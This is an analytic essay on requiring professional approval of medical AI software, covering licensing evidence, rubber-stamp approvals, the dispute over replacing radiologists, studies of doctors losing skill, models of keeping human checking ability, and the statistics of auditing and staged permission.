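The most persuasive argument for requiring approval is that a person can notice problems nobody planned for. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score calculated by software, and a fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could see other facts about the family, and some scores presumably didn't fit those facts.

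Software may eventually do some of this checking itself. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that indicates how far to trust the AI's reading of each mammogram. It detected 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. More than 99% of women in ordinary screening don't have cancer, so a figure as low as 94.6% means the test must have included far more cancers than usual. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in screening. They also don't show whether it would flag a reading as unreliable when given something entirely new, such as images from a faulty scanner.

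### Whom a licence protects

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing lets a profession limit its own numbers and so raise its prices. Some people then go without care or use worse alternatives, so licensing can lower the quality of care people get. Friedman preferred certification, in which the state announces who has met a standard but lets anyone offer the service. For medical software, this would mean publishing which products had passed a test and letting hospitals and patients choose.

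Licensing boards sometimes protect their members from competition. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015 and noted that most of the dentists' complaints were about the newcomers' low prices and few were about harm to customers.

In a 2000 study of Air Force recruits, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that states with stricter licensing rules for dentists had higher dental prices, but recruits from those states did not have healthier teeth. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) is closer to the question of approving software. It compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs on their own with states that allowed only doctors to prescribe them or required a doctor's supervision. The restrictions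 raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They had no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums, but both are crude measures that could miss a real difference in quality.

Other evidence favours the doctors. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance partly determined whether a patient saw a doctor or a nurse practitioner. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the next 30 days. But the two professions overlapped a great deal in performance. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

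Licensing has also saved lives. When American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7%, according to a 2020 study by Mark Anderson and colleagues. Licensing seems to do the most good when the worst providers are dangerous, and much less when it raises standards for people who are already well trained. If that also holds for software, a doctor's approval protects patients more when the software is an untested chatbot than when it is a program that has matched radiologists in a good trial. But all these studies compare human providers with each other, so they can't show how much protection a person adds by approving software.

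### When approval is a formality

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Some ban fully automated decisions, some let staff override the software, and some require staff to play a meaningful part. Green argues that all of them assume people can catch the software's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests they can't. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can adopt poor software, point to the person overseeing it as a safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

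A professional can give a required approval without reviewing the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims that did not match its list of accepted tests for a condition, and that its doctors then signed the denials in batches. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to review a patient's circumstances. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

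Defenders of approval can reply that such cases are a reason to improve approval rather than abolish it. A regulator could limit how many cases a doctor approves in an hour, or require the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the software's. Green's proposal goes further by requiring an agency to justify using the software at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both for public review before going ahead. A hospital would probably need to run an experiment like the one with CheXpert to produce that evidence. That seems reasonable for software used on thousands of patients, but a small hospital could hardly do it alone.

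### The dispute over replacing New York's radiologists

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, America's largest public hospital system, said at a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the rules changed. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he proposed a narrower change in which software would read scans first and radiologists would check those it found abnormal. Katz thought this could save a lot of money and let hospitals screen more women for breast cancer.

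This is case sorting rather than full automation. Katz also asked other hospital leaders to push for changes to New York's regulations. Those changes would not be enough for mammograms, because federal law requires a physician to interpret each one.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, supported Katz, saying that when the software finds nothing in a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. In the Swedish screening trial, cancers appeared between screenings in 16 to 18 of every 10,000 women. Some of these cancers grew after the scan, so they were not misses, but three in 10,000 would still be remarkably low. Lubarsky's figure may come from women at much lower risk, or it may count only cancers that a radiologist found on the same scan.

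Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that Lubarsky later said software correctly reads 99.97% of "essentially negative" scans in low-risk patients. This appears to be the same number, but taken literally it measures how often the software clears healthy women, not how many cancers it misses.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The article includes no evidence for this, and radiologists have an interest in the outcome. So do hospital executives, whom Suhail accused of being happy to cut costs even if it harms patients.

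Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to figures from Brunner reported by AuntMinnie, radiologists cost less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, and the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Dismissing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, or under 8% of the deficit. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will rescue a hospital system's finances, but it counts less against Katz's hope of screening more women, because savings that are small for a hospital system could still pay for many mammograms.

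Radiologists also raised the question of responsibility. The title of a reply in AuntMinnie, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*, sums up their argument. Its author, Rishi Seth, works for Rad AI, which sells reporting software to radiologists. Rad AI adds that software companies disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so if a hospital removed the radiologist, it would be unclear who was responsible. That is a real gap, but regulators could close it by making companies accept liability as a condition of letting their software work alone, much as Utah did for acne prescriptions.

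The dispute lacked a direct comparison of how many cancers a single radiologist and the software would each miss in the same group of women, who were followed for at least a year.

### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

A professional's approval protects patients only while the professional can still find errors. If software does most of the checking, professionals may get out of practice at finding them.

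The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

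The decline is unlikely to be chance, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or been in more of a hurry. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

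Detection also fell most at the clinic that had started with the highest rate, from 39.7% to about 28%. An unusually high rate over three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever software the clinic uses. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about six per 100 examinations in both periods.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because doctors get worse at working without it. Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software made little difference.

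A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
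|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher after the AI was removed mostly because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the examinations in the last period. The trial is reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish study. Its results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It also left out the smallest polyps, and it tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors might have lost no skill and just paid less attention on days without the AI.

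Sánchez found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. One before-and-after study is reason enough to measure the problem, but too little evidence to assume that every profession has it.

### Why better software can leave weaker checkers

Two economic models explain how the ability to check could disappear even if nobody behaves foolishly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat expertise as a stock that wears out and needs replacing. In their model, the new expertise that people gain in a year is

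δ × E^γ × (R + σM)^(1−γ),

where E is time spent studying, R is time spent on routine work, M is time spent practising on simulated cases, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how realistic the simulation is. The number δ sets the overall pace of learning, and γ sets how much study matters compared with practice. Each year, a fixed share of the existing stock is lost.

Because study and practice are multiplied together, neither can fully replace the other. If γ is 0.5 and trainees get only a quarter of the practice they used to, they gain expertise half as fast, and the stock of expertise eventually halves too. When software takes over the routine work on which juniors used to learn, there are eventually fewer seniors who can check the software. The economists call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Simulation can fill the gap, but if simulated cases are half as useful as real ones, replacing 15 hours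 of real practice takes 30 hours of simulation, which no patient pays for.

The model assumes that people learn to check by doing routine work, so it can't be evidence that they do. The number of training places in American radiology has grown, so juniors are still entering the field. But they might learn less if software reads the easy scans before they do.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses people together with an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. They measure the ability to tell faulty work from sound work with an index called d′, whose square is a sum:

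d′² = B + K + G.

B is what untrained people can see, K is trained skill, and G is what the automated checker adds. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, it catches a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

With B at 0.25, an organisation that has kept little skill (K = 0.48) catches 21.5% of errors when its checker fails and G drops to zero. With more than ten times as much skill (K = 5.12), it would catch 75%. But while a strong checker is working (G = 16), the extra skill would raise the share of errors caught only from 99.3% to 99.9%, so paying for practice hardly seems worthwhile.

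| Automated checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a simulation, not real organisations. The strong checker is still the best choice on average, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with it and 15.0% with the weak one. But a promise such as "our radiologists will take over if the software fails" may be false in the organisations with the best software. A hospital that can postpone routine scans for a week may not need much of a reserve, but an emergency department can't postpone its scans.

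The organisation in the model also knows when its checker has failed, but a radiologist who approves reports may get no warning if the software starts misreading images from a new scanner.

Other industries deal with this by requiring practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator has to work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. American law also sets a minimum number of mammograms that a physician must read. But mammograms read with software's help count too, so meeting the minimum doesn't show that a physician could still read them without the software.

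### Checking a sample instead of every case

A hospital or regulator that doubts the value of having a professional approve every case has three main alternatives. It can audit a sample of the software's decisions, require the software to pass a test, or give it more freedom in stages. All three have trouble catching rare errors.

If a share p of decisions contains a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain none is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, an auditor needs a sample of about 3/p decisions. The sample must be larger if auditors overlook some errors.

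| Serious errors | Cases to check | Cases to check if auditors notice 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 37,000 |

Finding one error is also much easier than noticing that the software has got worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 cases to 2 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 23,500 cases from before the increase and as many from after it.

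Auditing a sample of cases is cheap but does little for the individual patient. Suppose software clears 100,000 X-rays a year, 100 of them wrongly, and a radiologist costs $10 per X-ray and would notice 60% of the errors. Rereading every X-ray costs $1 million and corrects 60 errors, at about $16,700 each. Rereading a sample of 3,000 costs $30,000 and corrects about two. The audit is worthwhile only if the hospital learns something from those two that prevents many of the others, such as that the software fails on one kind of scanner. But if the software makes only ten errors a year, rereading every X-ray costs about $167,000 per corrected error, and the hospital could probably protect patients better by spending the money elsewhere.

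A hospital can get more from an audit by choosing the cases carefully, for example by starting with patients who were later diagnosed with cancer and checking what the software reported on their earlier scans. Hospitals can also pool their results. The American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* describes a national registry that helps practices monitor their software. Fifty hospitals that each checked 600 cases would together have the 30,000 needed to find an error that occurs once in 10,000. Pooling works less well for a fault that affects only one of the fifty. An audit also keeps radiologists in practice if they read the scans without seeing the software's answer.

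A performance standard requires a company to show that its software is accurate enough before the software works alone. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the company must test it on about 300 patients with cancer, with no misses. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, that means screening about 50,000 women. Using stored images of known cancers is much faster, but the software may do worse in hospitals that didn't supply images. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two American radiology societies raised this problem when they asked the FDA to wait. They said there were no research-based criteria for ensuring that autonomous software works across different hospitals. Radiologists should take the same test, because failing a standard that they would also fail is a poor reason to keep software out.

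An organisation can also test the people who approve its cases. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among otherwise correct cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. They calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are enough to distinguish an organisation that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%. A hospital whose radiologists caught only five of 50 planted errors would learn within weeks, rather than through later lawsuits, that their approval was a formality.

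Staged permission, as in Utah's prescription pilots, limits the harm while evidence builds up. If doctors approve the first 300 decisions beforehand and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. If the software then makes 3,000 decisions that doctors review only afterwards, as many as 30 could be seriously wrong, so doctors must review them quickly enough for the software to be stopped after the first few errors. If they find no serious errors in those 3,000 either, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the next stage can be ten times larger. But companies often update their software, and an update can introduce new errors. The evidence from earlier stages then no longer fully applies, and a regulator has to decide how much of the testing the company must repeat.
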